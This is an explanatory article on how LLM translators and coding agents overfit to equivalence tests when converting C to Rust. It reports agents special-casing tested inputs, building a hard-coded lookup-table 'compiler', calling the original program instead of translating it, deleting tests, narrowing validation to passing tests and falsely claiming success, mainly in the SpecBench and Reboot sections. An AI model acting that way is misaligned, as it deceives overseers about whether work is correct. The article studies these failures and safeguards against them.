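# Overfitting to equivalence tests in language-model translation from C to Rust

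## How translators that test and repair their own output work

C-to-Rust translation rewrites C programs in Rust. C has long been the main language of operating systems and embedded devices, and Rust is a newer language for the same kind of work. C programmers must manage memory themselves, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) attributes up to 70% of high-severity security vulnerabilities to such mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects most of them before the program runs, except in code marked `unsafe`. Because rewriting old C by hand is slow and expensive, TRACTOR, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, aims to automate the work, and many research groups now use language models for it. Older tools such as C2Rust translate by fixed rules and produce mostly `unsafe` Rust. Language models write more natural Rust,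 but it is not guaranteed to do what the original C did.

A Rust translation can compile and still behave differently from the original C. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) gives an example from a translator called VERT. The C function returns the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1), but the Rust version adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². Both return 0 for n = 0 and 1 for n = 1, but for n = 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) treats compiling as the bare minimum and equivalent behavior as the next level. Developers mostly assess equivalence by testing, because formal proof methods are hard to apply to whole repositories.

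A *differential test* runs the C and the Rust on the same input and compares their outputs. The original C is the *oracle*, the source of the right answer, so nobody has to write down expected results. A *counterexample* is an input on which the two programs differ, and a *fuzzer* is a program that automatically generates many inputs to find one. The *equivalence check* is the method used to decide whether a translation counts as equivalent, which can be tests, a fuzzer, a symbolic tool or a mixture.

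In 25 of the 34 language-model translators that Hassnain surveyed, test inputs also run inside a *repair loop*, in which the model revises its Rust after seeing what went wrong. The model is then trying to pass the tests. Its translation can pass them and still behave differently from the C, either because it fits only the tested inputs or because something has weakened the tests.

### One loop, step by step

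*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple loop. The system first gives the model the C code with a short prompt to translate it and keep all identifiers unchanged, which helps the fuzzing later. It then runs the Rust compiler on the model's answer, along with clippy, a tool that flags suspicious or clumsy code. It sends any errors back to the model under the words "You made the following mistakes".

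Once the code passes both tools, the system generates a test harness in C. The harness turns raw bytes from the fuzzer into function arguments and global variables, calls the C and Rust functions, and compares the results. A crash counts against the translation only if the Rust crashes and the C does not. The fuzzer runs for a fixed time. If it finds a counterexample, the model receives that counterexample in the same form as the compiler errors and tries again, for at most five iterations. If the time runs out first, the system records a success.

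If the fuzzer times out, the programs may be equivalent, or the fuzzer may never have generated an input on which they differ. Weiss and colleagues concede that a timeout doesn't prove equivalence, but regard it as a strong indication because the fuzzer explores the inputs thoroughly and their functions are small. Their 50 C files average 40 lines. The argument is reasonable at that size but gets weaker as programs grow.

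Their results show how much harder it is for a translation to pass the fuzzer than to compile. They report pass@5, the estimated chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds, for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Without feedback, it was 0.88 for compiling and 0.69 for also passing the fuzzer. One round of feedback raised these to 0.98 and 0.78. Three more rounds raised the figure for compiling to 1.00, but the figure for also passing the fuzzer only to 0.79. The newer reasoning models in the study started higher and also gained most from the first round. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTrans*, also report a gain from iterative repair. In their study of 2,653 C programs, GPT-4o's rate of successful translations rose from 54% to 80%.

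### What the model gets to see

Feedback can take several forms. An early comparison came from Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, who built a system called FLOURINE and ran it with five models of that time on 408 code samples, 112 of them in C and the rest in Go. FLOURINE first repairs compiler errors. It then fuzzes the translation for five minutes and accepts it if no counterexample turns up. Otherwise it builds a new prompt by one of four strategies, within a budget of five attempts:

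- Restart: throw the translation away and send the original prompt again.
- Hinted restart: throw it away, but add to the original prompt some inputs on which the programs agreed and some on which they differed.
- Counterexample-guided repair: show the model its faulty Rust together with counterexamples, and ask for changes that produce the expected outputs.
- Conversational repair: do the same, but keep the exchange going, so that the model also sees up to three of its earlier failed attempts.

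Eniser and colleagues found that both ways of restarting a translation consistently worked better than both ways of repairing one. The best strategy improved success rates by 7% to 21%. They suspect that repair did worse because of the counterexamples, in which the fuzzer had filled large data structures with random values. These made little sense to a human reader and perhaps to a model as well.

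This result and the gains that Weiss and colleagues found seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. FLOURINE handled compiler errors before applying any of its four strategies, so comparing the strategies isolates the effect of counterexamples. In the Weiss loop, the first round of feedback also includes compiler errors, and the final result rose by about as much as the compile rate did, so much of the benefit may have come from the compiler's messages.

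FLOURINE's fuzzer also had to pass data between two languages. It generates inputs as Rust values, converts them to JSON, a common text format for structured data, and loads them into the original program. It returns the outputs the same way and compares the whole program state, including anything the function changed. Types that could not be converted caused 52.6% of all failures, so the reported success rates (47.3% for the best model) probably leave out some correct translations. Missed counterexamples inflate the rates, and Hassnain later found defective files among the translations released as successes. The fuzzer covered 97% of code lines on average, but coverage only shows that a line ran. In the hexagonal-number example, the single input n = 1 runs every line of the wrong Rust function and gives the right answer.

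### From scripts to agents

In both of these systems, a script decides each step and the model only answers prompts. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) contrasts these scripted conversations with *agents*, language models that run programs, edit files and choose their own next step until they reach a goal. The paper's system, the Washington ACTOR, gives an agent two main instructions. The first is to translate the project and fix errors until it compiles. The second is to validate the result against the C code, reproducing even behavior that looks like a bug. The agent decides which functions to test first, what inputs to use and how to repair any mismatch.

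When they also ran the system without the validation step, 337 of the 338 translations in the TRACTOR benchmark compiled, but only 230 passed the benchmark's tests, which the agent never saw. With validation, 325 passed. Nearly all of the gain came from one demanding program, the digital-signature code SPHINCS+, which counts as 128 cases because it builds in 128 configurations. Its passes rose from 36 to 128. Many of the other programs passed without validation. Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that the agent's own tests typically cover the code paths it already understands from the C, and may miss subtle edge cases.

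Longer tasks need more supervision. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Reboot, which translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines in runs of 28 to 90 hours. A worker agent edits the code and, after each attempt, reports a status such as BLOCKED, MORE_WORK or DONE. The report is often wrong, so other agents compile the code, review it and run the tests before the system accepts a DONE status. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the Singapore ACToR, which is unrelated to the Washington system of the same name. It uses a second agent to search for inputs on which the C and Rust programs behave differently.

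### Equivalence and the generalization gap

Li and colleagues also state the problem formally. Let `c` be the C program and `rs` its Rust translation. For a single input `t`, the pointwise check `IsEq*(c, rs, t)` runs both programs on `t` and reports whether their external behavior matches, including printed output, error messages and changes to files. The real goal is `IsEq(c, rs)`, which requires a match on every input in a set `U`:

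`IsEq(c, rs)` holds if and only if `IsEq*(c, rs, t)` holds for all `t ∈ U`.

A translator `F` receives the C program `c` and a small set of seed tests `T₀`, and returns a Rust translation `rs = F(c, T₀)`. If the translation passes its tests, `IsEq*` holds for every `t` in `T₀`. Passing doesn't show that `IsEq*` holds for the other inputs in `U`, and even a function that takes one 32-bit integer has more than four billion possible inputs.

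The comparison has to exclude inputs that trigger *undefined behavior*, which is any C operation to which the language standard gives no meaning, such as writing past the end of an array or overflowing a signed integer. The result can depend on the compiler, the operating system or the processor, so no Rust program can be sure of reproducing it, and no Rust result counts as wrong. Li and colleagues exclude from `U` only the inputs that make the C program violate memory safety. This keeps too many inputs, because a signed integer can overflow without violating memory safety. Hassnain counts a difference only where the C program shows no undefined behavior of any kind, which gives a more exact definition: a translation is *equivalent* if it produces the same observable output as the C program on every input for which the C program is well-defined.

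Some systems aim for less than full equivalence. *Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that translates and tests a program piece by piece and requires only that outputs match on a given finite set of test inputs. *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "soft equivalence" for a program that passes its end-to-end tests. Both definitions are limited to what a finite set of tests can establish, so a translation can satisfy either one and still fail on ordinary inputs the tests don't cover.

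Measuring how well a translation that passes its tests handles other inputs requires two sets of tests. *Visible tests* are those that the translator can run or whose results it receives during repair. *Held-out tests* are those that no part of the repair loop has run or seen. Li and colleagues use the term *generalization gap* for cases where a translation passes its seed tests but fails on unseen inputs. The gap can be calculated as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Reboot's six translations passed all of the tests the system was given and between 62% and 92% of a separate set that Wang and colleagues had withheld from it, so their gaps range from 8 to 38 percentage points. The gap depends on both sets of tests, and it grows if the held-out tests are harder or exercise other features, even when the model has not fitted its code to the visible tests. A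 translation with a gap of zero can still contain errors that neither set reaches.

### Three ways for a wrong translation to pass

Suppose the visible tests for the hexagonal-number function are n = 0 and n = 1. A Rust translation that computes n² passes both. This is an ordinary translation error, which the loop can't detect because no test exposes it.

Adding a test for n = 3 shows the model that its function returned 9 where the C function returned 15. The model could correct the formula, or it could add a line that returns 15 whenever n is 3. That line would make all three tests pass, but the function would still return 16 instead of 28 for n = 4. Adding such a line is *special-casing*, which means writing code that gives the right answer for particular tested inputs without implementing the general behavior.

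An agent that can edit the test files could also make the incorrect Rust function pass by deleting the test for n = 3 or loosening the comparison until 9 and 15 count as equal. Something similar happened when Reboot translated the interpreter picoc. A worker reported DONE while a test was missing from the program that runs the tests, and the validating agent noticed. A missing test weakens the check even if it was left out by mistake.

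A check can also be weak without anyone having tampered with it. In a *vacuous pass*, the verifier records a pass without ever making the comparison it was meant to make. An error missed this way counts as an ordinary error, because no test reached it. *Mutation testing* measures how weak a check is by planting known bugs in a program and counting the share that the check catches.

A held-out test at n = 4 fails in all three hexagonal-number cases, so the generalization gap alone cannot distinguish them. Rerunning the original tests from a clean copy would expose the deleted test, but the untested error and the special case would pass again. Someone has to read the Rust to find the special case. The remedies also differ. Ordinary errors require more, and more varied, test inputs. Extra inputs help less against special-casing if the model sees all of them during repair, so some have to stay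 hidden. Preventing tampering requires keeping the tests and the code that runs them out of the agent's reach.

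## How repair comes to fit only the tested inputs

### One counterexample, three repairs

C and Rust read numbers out of text by different rules, so number parsing is an easy place for a translation to go wrong. Hassnain found such defects in released translations, one of them in a Roman-numeral decoder. A simpler function shows how a repair loop might respond to one:

```c
long read_number(const char *s) {
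    return strtol(s, NULL, 10);
}
```

The C library function `strtol` skips any white space at the start of a string, accepts a plus or minus sign, reads decimal digits until it reaches some other character, and ignores the rest. If it finds no digits, it returns 0. If the number is too big, it returns the largest value that fits, which on 64-bit Linux is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807.

A model might translate the function with `parse`, Rust's standard way of turning a string into a number:

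```rust
fn read_number(s: &str) -> i64 {
    s.parse::<i64>().unwrap_or(0)
}
```

`parse` succeeds only when the whole string is an integer that fits the type, so a space, a letter or a decimal point causes an error. `unwrap_or(0)` replaces any error with 0. The C function also returns 0 for `"abc"` and for an empty string, and the two functions agree on `"7"` and `"-3"`, so the translation looks faithful.

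Now suppose a fuzzer tries `" 12"`, with a space in front. The C returns 12 and the Rust returns 0. The loop reports this counterexample, and the model has at least three ways to make it go away. It can add an exact-match guard at the top of the function:

```rust
if s == " 12" { return 12; }
```

It can trim white space from the string before parsing it:

```rust
s.trim().parse::<i64>().unwrap_or(0)
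```

Or it can read the longest numeric prefix, as C does:

```rust
fn read_number(s: &str) -> i64 {
    let b = s.as_bytes();
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < b.len() && matches!(b[i], b' ' | 9..=13) { i += 1; }
    let neg = b.get(i) == Some(&b'-');
    if neg || b.get(i) == Some(&b'+') { i += 1; }
    let mut n: i64 = 0;
    while i < b.len() && b[i].is_ascii_digit() {
        let d = (b[i] - b'0') as i64;
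        n = n.saturating_mul(10);
        n = if neg { n.saturating_sub(d) } else { n.saturating_add(d) };
        i += 1;
    }
    n
}
```

The codes 9 to 13 are the tab and the four control characters after it, which C also counts as white space. The saturating operations stop at the largest or smallest value that fits, as `strtol` does.

| Input | C | First translation | Guard | Trimming | Numeric prefix |
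|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"7"` | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| `"abc"` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `" 12"` | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| `" 13"` | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| `"3.14"` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| twenty nines | largest value | 0 | 0 | 0 | largest value |

All three repairs pass the reported counterexample and the earlier tests, so a loop that checks only those inputs accepts whichever one the model writes. Only the guard is special-casing. Trimming applies a general rule that works for padded integers but fails on `"3.14"`, which is an ordinary error that no test has reached. Even the numeric-prefix version could easily contain a mistake that the tests miss. Rust's built-in `is_ascii_whitespace` doesn't count the vertical tab as whitespace, so a version that used it would differ from the C on any number preceded by a vertical tab, and few test suites include such an input.

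The C source in the model's prompt calls `strtol` by name, so the model doesn't have to infer the rule from the counterexample. But the wording of the request can still favor a narrow fix. In FLOURINE's repair prompt, Eniser and colleagues tell the model to change the code "to obtain expected outputs for the given test inputs", and the guard satisfies that instruction.

FLOURINE also puts several counterexamples, up to four, into one prompt if they all follow the same path through the faulty Rust. Both `" 12"` and `"3.14"` end in the error branch of the first translation, so the model could receive them together. Trimming would then not fix both, but two guards would. Each extra counterexample makes the list of guards longer, while the numeric-prefix rule stays the same.

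The guard will keep passing if the loop reruns a fixed list of tests after the repair. A fuzzer that generates new inputs, like the one in the loop that Weiss and colleagues built, can expose the guard in the next round by trying `" 13"` or `"3.14"`.

### The arithmetic of selection

A wrong translation can also pass by luck, without any fitting. Suppose it gives the wrong output on a share *p* of inputs, and the check draws *n* test inputs independently from the same source. The translation passes all of them with probability `(1 − p)^n`. A translation that is wrong on 1% of inputs therefore has a 0.99^45, or about 64%, chance of passing 45 tests. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 tests, or 2,995 if the translation is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. In general, getting below 5% takes roughly 3/*p* tests.

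A repair loop raises the odds of a wrong result because it tries several candidates and keeps the first one that passes the tests. If each of *k* wrong candidates passes with probability *q*, and their chances are independent, at least one passes with probability `1 − (1 − q)^k`. With ten candidates and a 5% chance for each, some wrong candidate passes about 40% of the time. With five candidates, the limit in both FLOURINE and the Weiss loop, the figure is 23%. These figures assume that every candidate is wrong, but in practice the model may write a correct one first, which ends the loop.

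Running more tests can offset the added risk from having several candidates. To keep the overall risk from ten candidates at 5%, each candidate's chance of passing every test despite being wrong must fall to about 0.5%. If each is wrong on 1% of inputs, that takes 525 tests instead of the 299 needed for one candidate, a small increase for a fuzzer. Selection would be a minor problem if real tests and candidates were independent, but they usually aren't.

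One reason is that the formula holds only for tests that did not influence the code. Once the model has seen `" 12"`, the next version of its translation will almost certainly pass that test, however it handles other strings. Rerunning the same 45 tests after five rounds of repair therefore gives far fewer than 45 new chances to catch an error.

Test inputs also tend to resemble each other. If all 45 tests are plain integers such as `"7"` and `"250"`, the trimming repair is as certain to pass all of them as to pass one. On strings of eight random printable characters, the same repair is wrong about one time in ten, because about a tenth of such strings begin with a nonzero number and then continue with something else. Its chance of passing 45 such tests is under 1%. The share *p* therefore depends on the source of the inputs as well as on the translation. Random strings are still a poor way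 to find the original bug, because only about one in a thousand begins with a space and then a nonzero number.

The candidates may not be independent either, since one model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *X-Coder*. They trained models on programming-contest problems and chose the expected output for each test by majority vote among solutions that other models had written. With four solutions from DeepSeek's R1 model, the vote gave the right output 89.9% of the time. Replacing two of them with solutions from the Qwen3 model raised this to 92.6%. The comparison had no pool of Qwen3 solutions alone, so the gain could be due to shared mistakes among R1's solutions or to Qwen3 being more accurate.

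If candidates share their mistakes, the 40% figure is too high. Ten versions with the same error will mostly pass or fail together, which brings the risk back toward 5%. But if the tests miss that error, all ten versions pass, and their agreement is no evidence that they are correct.

### Overfitting in older repair tools

Researchers knew of this problem in automated program repair well before they used language models to make the repairs. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from a first-year university course. Each tool takes a faulty program and some tests, then tries many edits in search of one that makes every test pass. GenProg starts from random patches, favors those that pass more tests, and then combines and mutates them. TrpAutoRepair makes one random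 edit at a time and drops a patch as soon as it fails a test.

Earlier evaluations had mostly used the same tests to build a patch and to judge it, but Smith and colleagues used two separate sets. The course instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other to cover every branch of a reference solution, mostly using KLEE, a tool that works out which inputs will reach each branch of a program. They gave one set to the repair tool and held out the other. They said that a patch *overfits*, a term from machine learning, if it passed every test the tool was given but failed some of the held-out tests.

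Many patches overfit, and they often broke behavior that the tool's tests barely covered. Test sets with higher coverage led to better patches, and the instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated tests did. When TrpAutoRepair worked on programs that already passed most of their tests, the patched program was often worse than the original. Removing unnecessary changes from a patch didn't reduce overfitting, and combining several patches for the same bug reduced it only slightly.

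Neither tool could have written the guard for `" 12"`. They can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, and they cannot insert an expected output. Their patches overfit because the tools tried many edits and kept any that passed. The test sets were also small, with 6 to 10 tests per program. A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs would pass ten independent tests 35% of the time.

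The students who wrote the programs overfit too, and neither tool did significantly better. An automatic grader ran the instructor's tests on each submission and reported only how many there were and how many had passed. The students never saw the tests, but they could use the results to guide their next submission, so the tests count as visible rather than held-out.

### How often coding agents special-case

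Unlike GenProg, a language model can read an expected output and write it into the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring how much coding agents game their tests. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

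Each task comes with visible tests that check one feature at a time and held-out tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check `SELECT`, `JOIN` and `GROUP BY` separately, and a held-out query may use all three. The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, which tells the agent to expect features to be used together. The reference solutions pass both sets.

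For a candidate program *c*, they calculate the generalization gap

`Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)`,

from its pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. They call it the "reward hacking gap", reward hacking being the practice of getting a high score without doing the intended job. That name is too narrow for what the formula measures, since an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together also produces a positive gap.

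The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, though none eliminated the gap. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the reported gaps may be too large for current models.

The gap grew with the size of the program. The paper's abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, and its body reports 27. According to the body, this is growth in the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not in the typical gap. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

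Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact, which rises much faster than the number of visible tests. In their benchmark, the short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, about a ninth as many tests per line. Some of the growth may therefore reflect thinner testing of large programs. The same problem could affect C-to-Rust translation if a project's test suite doesn't keep pace with its code.

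An outer program repeatedly asked the agents for revisions and chose which version to develop further. Extra search steps did not reliably close the gap. The average gap, excluding the top and bottom quarters of runs, stayed above zero throughout. It rose late in the search under two of the three search methods and was flatter under the third, which always kept the version with the best visible score so far. The worst gaps often grew as the search went on. More steps give an agent more time to build the program properly, but also more chances to find a version that only looks right on the visible tests.

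An earlier version of the research, included as an appendix to the paper, found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The code got faster on its own in a larger share of tasks than those in which it also sped up the larger job that used it, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The clearest example of special-casing came from the task of building a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and recorded their outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. Its own "compiler" hashed the source code it received, looked up the stored output, and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

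Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the lookup table instead because it compared only visible scores. A C-to-Rust agent could build such a table with less effort, because it can get the right outputs by running the original C program.

Another program passed every visible test of the SQL database task but only 35% of the held-out ones. It handled each SQL feature in a separate piece of code, and those pieces did not share information about tables and columns. A query that joined two tables and then grouped the result by a column from the join failed because the grouping code could not find that column. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. This is closer to the trimming in the `strtol` example than to the guard. The task has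 only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by about nine points.

Zhao and colleagues read the agents' programs and sorted them by type of failure. Deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Rust under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 C programs as its development tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap arose because it accepted invalid C programs instead of rejecting them, which its development tests had never checked. Fitting to the visible tests can't explain the gap, because the compiler wasn't developed against either set of SpecBench tests, though Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too.

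Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They conclude that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but hasn't been told what is missing, and can make things worse when the work is too hard for it.

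**Counts from programming contests.** Two other studies looked for special-casing in the code itself and got very different results. In the X-Coder study, Wu and colleagues read 700 solutions to 175 contest problems, written by a model after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for the share of tests passed. Sixty of the solutions (8.6%) contained a shortcut: 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test. The other also contained a correct general algorithm, so it didn't need the hard-coded samples.

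Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found much less. They ran five models on MiniLCB, a set of 100 contest problems, in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 sessions in total. The agents could see and run every test, and the prompt included the sentence "These are the only tests I care about." There were two cases of cheating, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, found one visible test that contradicted it, and added an exact-match guard for that test. This is almost exactly the first repair in the `strtol` example.

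Two cases in 2,000 is a rate of 0.1%, which may be an undercount. A language model picked out the suspicious solutions, and the researchers read only those, so they would have missed anything it overlooked. Without held-out tests, they also couldn't detect programs that followed a wrong rule but happened to pass. Each problem had 2 to 45 tests, with a median of 22. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 22 independent tests about 80% of the time.

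Differences in the models and the setup probably explain much of the gap between the two rates. The X-Coder models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and each solution came from a single attempt, with no chance to run tests and make repairs. The MiniLCB agents could keep working until their solutions passed. In both studies, models seem to take shortcuts when they are stuck. Nearly all of X-Coder's shortcuts were in solutions that failed, and GPT-5.5 added its guard when its own rule stopped working. If the same is true of translation, special-casing should be most common on the hardest functions, and an average over many easy ones would hide it.

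### How far this carries over to C-to-Rust

None of these studies involved translating C into Rust. SpecBench agents worked from a specification, and the contest models from a problem statement. MiniLCB included 500 sessions in Rust, but there was no C program to match. A model translating C has two advantages over these agents. The C source defines the behavior completely wherever the C is well-defined, so the model has less need to infer a rule from tests. The C program can also supply the right output for any new input, so the check doesn't have to reuse old ones, but a loop that reruns a fixed test suite doesn't use this advantage.

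Documented cases of special-casing are hard to find in C-to-Rust work. Several of the defects Hassnain traced to the Rust source, such as a function that ignores one of its arguments, look like ordinary translation errors. Eniser and colleagues did not cite overfitting when explaining why FLOURINE's repairs did worse than its restarts. These observations are weak evidence that special-casing is rare, because few studies were designed to detect it. Of the 25 translators whose repair loops run test inputs, Hassnain found only six with any reported results on inputs the loop had not used.

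The pressure to pass tests can also arise earlier, when developers train the translation model. In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five test inputs for each C function and ran the C to get the right outputs. During training, a translation that fails to compile or passes none of the five tests scores −1, and any other translation scores the share of tests it passes. This score makes up half of the reward. The other half comes from a second model that rates the translator's reasoning, but that model was trained on results from the same kind of five-input tests, so it may miss the same errors. For one model with 7 billion parameters, this training raised the share of correct translations on a public benchmark from 68% to 71%, as measured by tests. Luo and colleagues acknowledge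 that a translation may pass and still differ from the C on other inputs, and they did not measure special-casing. During training, the model receives the C function without the test inputs, so it cannot copy them into its code. However, a translation that is wrong on a tenth of inputs would still pass all five tests, if they are independent, and earn the full test score 59% of the time.

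## How agents bypass or weaken the check, and what stops them

An agent can often change the tests because it works with files and a command line, whereas the model in a scripted loop such as FLOURINE cannot. The agent needs this access for a long translation, but can also use it to delete tests, run only some of them, or submit a program that doesn't translate the C at all. Training may encourage such shortcuts. In 2026, Luo and colleagues rewarded their translation model partly for the share of tests it passed, and that kind of reward is the same for correct code as for incorrect code that passes the same tests.

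The most detailed record of such behavior comes from Reboot. Wang and colleagues published a log of every time a human user stepped in, and they describe two further runs that failed. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, in the company's coding tool, Claude Code, so newer models may behave differently.

### The agents in Reboot

Reboot gives each agent one role. The Translator writes the Rust. The Validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded return values or skipped tests. The CodeReviewer looks for `unsafe` blocks and poor code, and double-checks the Validator's results. A Cleanup agent prepares the finished version for saving. A Manager reads the other agents' reports, chooses which one works next, and sends it instructions. The Manager can read the code but not edit it.

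Reboot also splits the translation into levels. A Simplifier agent removes features from the C interpreter, one or a few at a time, until almost nothing is left. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version can only print fixed strings. Each version is a complete program with its own tests. The Translator starts with the smallest version and adds the features back level by level. Each level must pass its tests before the next one begins.

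The Manager escalates problems it can't resolve to another agent. That agent handles routine cases, such as a badly formatted report, and passes the rest to the human user. Across the six translations, the Managers escalated 125 problems, of which 29 reached the user, who spent about five minutes on each.

### Two failed runs on pocketpy

Both failed runs involved pocketpy, a 23,271-line Python interpreter that was the largest of the six programs. To find out how much the levels helped, Wang and colleagues had Reboot translate the whole program at once.

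In the first attempt, the Translator called the original C program instead of translating it. This was noticed, but Wang and colleagues do not say by which agent or person. The Manager then directed a real translation, decided that the task was too complex, and declared failure. It could declare failure in every run but did so only in this one. After 5.4 hours, the Rust passed 11 of the 83 tests.

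A Rust program that runs the C program and returns its output is correct on every input, including held-out ones. Its generalization gap is therefore zero, and extra test inputs would not expose the shortcut. The program also needs no `unsafe` code, because Rust treats starting another program as safe. To detect the shortcut, someone has to read the Rust code or run it where the C program is missing.

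For the second attempt, Wang and colleagues removed the option of declaring failure. This time the Manager stopped following its written procedure and told the Validator and the CodeReviewer to check only the tests that already passed. The run finished. As a double check, Reboot then repeated the translation and validation with a new Manager, which did the same thing.

No agent stopped either run, and Wang and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem. The Rust code passed 50 of the 83 tests, so running all of them would have exposed it. The result resembles a vacuous pass, except that an agent caused it.

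The Manager gave up openly when it could declare failure, but when it couldn't, it arranged a validation that was bound to succeed. This suggests that agents should always have an acceptable way to report failure, although the evidence is one attempt of each kind. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that each task should stay small, because once a task is too hard for the Translator, the Manager becomes unreliable too. With the levels restored, Reboot did complete pocketpy.

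### Deleted tests and false claims of success

The main translations had problems too. At level 8 of mujs, the Validator was supposed to keep the Rust tests in step with the C tests for that level, but it deleted 21 of them, saying they needed features the Rust didn't support yet. The Manager could not correct this and escalated it to the human user, who rejected the deletion and told the Validator that any test in the C suite for that level describes something the Rust has to do.

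The Validator seems to have misunderstood its job, but deleting the tests had the same effect as cheating, because tests that the Rust code could not pass were no longer counted. Wang and colleagues classify six of the 29 interventions as corrections of misbehaving agents, and this is the only one of the six in which an agent deleted Rust tests.

More often, workers claimed success or asked to stop while tests were still failing:

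| Program | Level | Tests passed | What the worker reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 4.6 | 134 of 191 | Success |
| wren | 0.4 | 100 of 107 | Success |
| wren | 5 | 484 of 526 | Estimated 10 to 17 more days and asked whether to stop |
| pocketpy | 1 | 35 of 44 | Suggested accepting the result |
| pocketpy | 7 | 59 of 61 | Asked whether to accept the result |

The Managers escalated all five cases, and the human user insisted each time that every test must pass. These cases are the least worrying because the failing tests remained visible. A few lines of code could reject any claim of success made while a test is failing. After the first wren case, the user told the Manager to treat such claims as unfinished work in future without asking.

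When the Simplifier removes a feature from the C program, it also has to remove that feature's tests, and it can easily remove too many. Reboot checks for this by measuring coverage, the share of the C code that the remaining tests run. If coverage falls sharply, either some of the removed feature's code is still there or the Simplifier has deleted tests for other features.

At one level of wren, coverage fell by 11.13% after the Simplifier removed 125 tests. The agent argued that the untested code was necessary infrastructure, but the human user told it to restore the tests and check each removal individually. In the translation of gnu-bc, a calculator language, an agent reported that coverage had improved. The next measurement gave the old figures, and the human user ordered a new validation. For pocketpy, however, the human user agreed to accept a 7.7% drop if two more rounds brought no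 progress. A test that goes missing at a lower level should return by the final level, which uses the complete original suite.

The human user also relaxed the equivalence requirement. The Rust version of picoc, an interpreter for a subset of C, still contained `unsafe` code for a few operating-system calls. The user decided that the Rust version should stop with an error message on two of them, `fork` and `ftruncate`. The translation passes all 154 visible tests, but it behaves differently from the C on any program that uses either call. Unlike a deleted test, this exception is on record, so later users can find it.

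### A repair agent that can edit its tests

In Reboot, the Translator may not change a test, even one that looks wrong. It has to report the problem, and the Validator then decides whether the test or the translation is at fault. For example, the Translator found what looked like a wrong variable name in a pocketpy test. The human user had the Validator compare the test with the C version and correct the test only if the mistake was real.

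Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, describe a looser arrangement. In their system, RustPrint, one agent translates a C project's tests into Rust. A repair agent then receives each failing test, with a prompt to make it pass by fixing "test code or production code as appropriate", where production code means the translated program. The prompt later adds "Avoid modifying the test file", and Le-Anh and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the agent updates only the translated code.

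The agent's tools don't enforce that. Its editor blocks changes to the original C but allows them anywhere in the Rust project, and the prompt includes a test file among its examples of paths to view or edit. Making the test files read-only would not fully solve the problem, because RustPrint places some tests inside the source files they test. An agent with permission to edit such a file can also change its tests.

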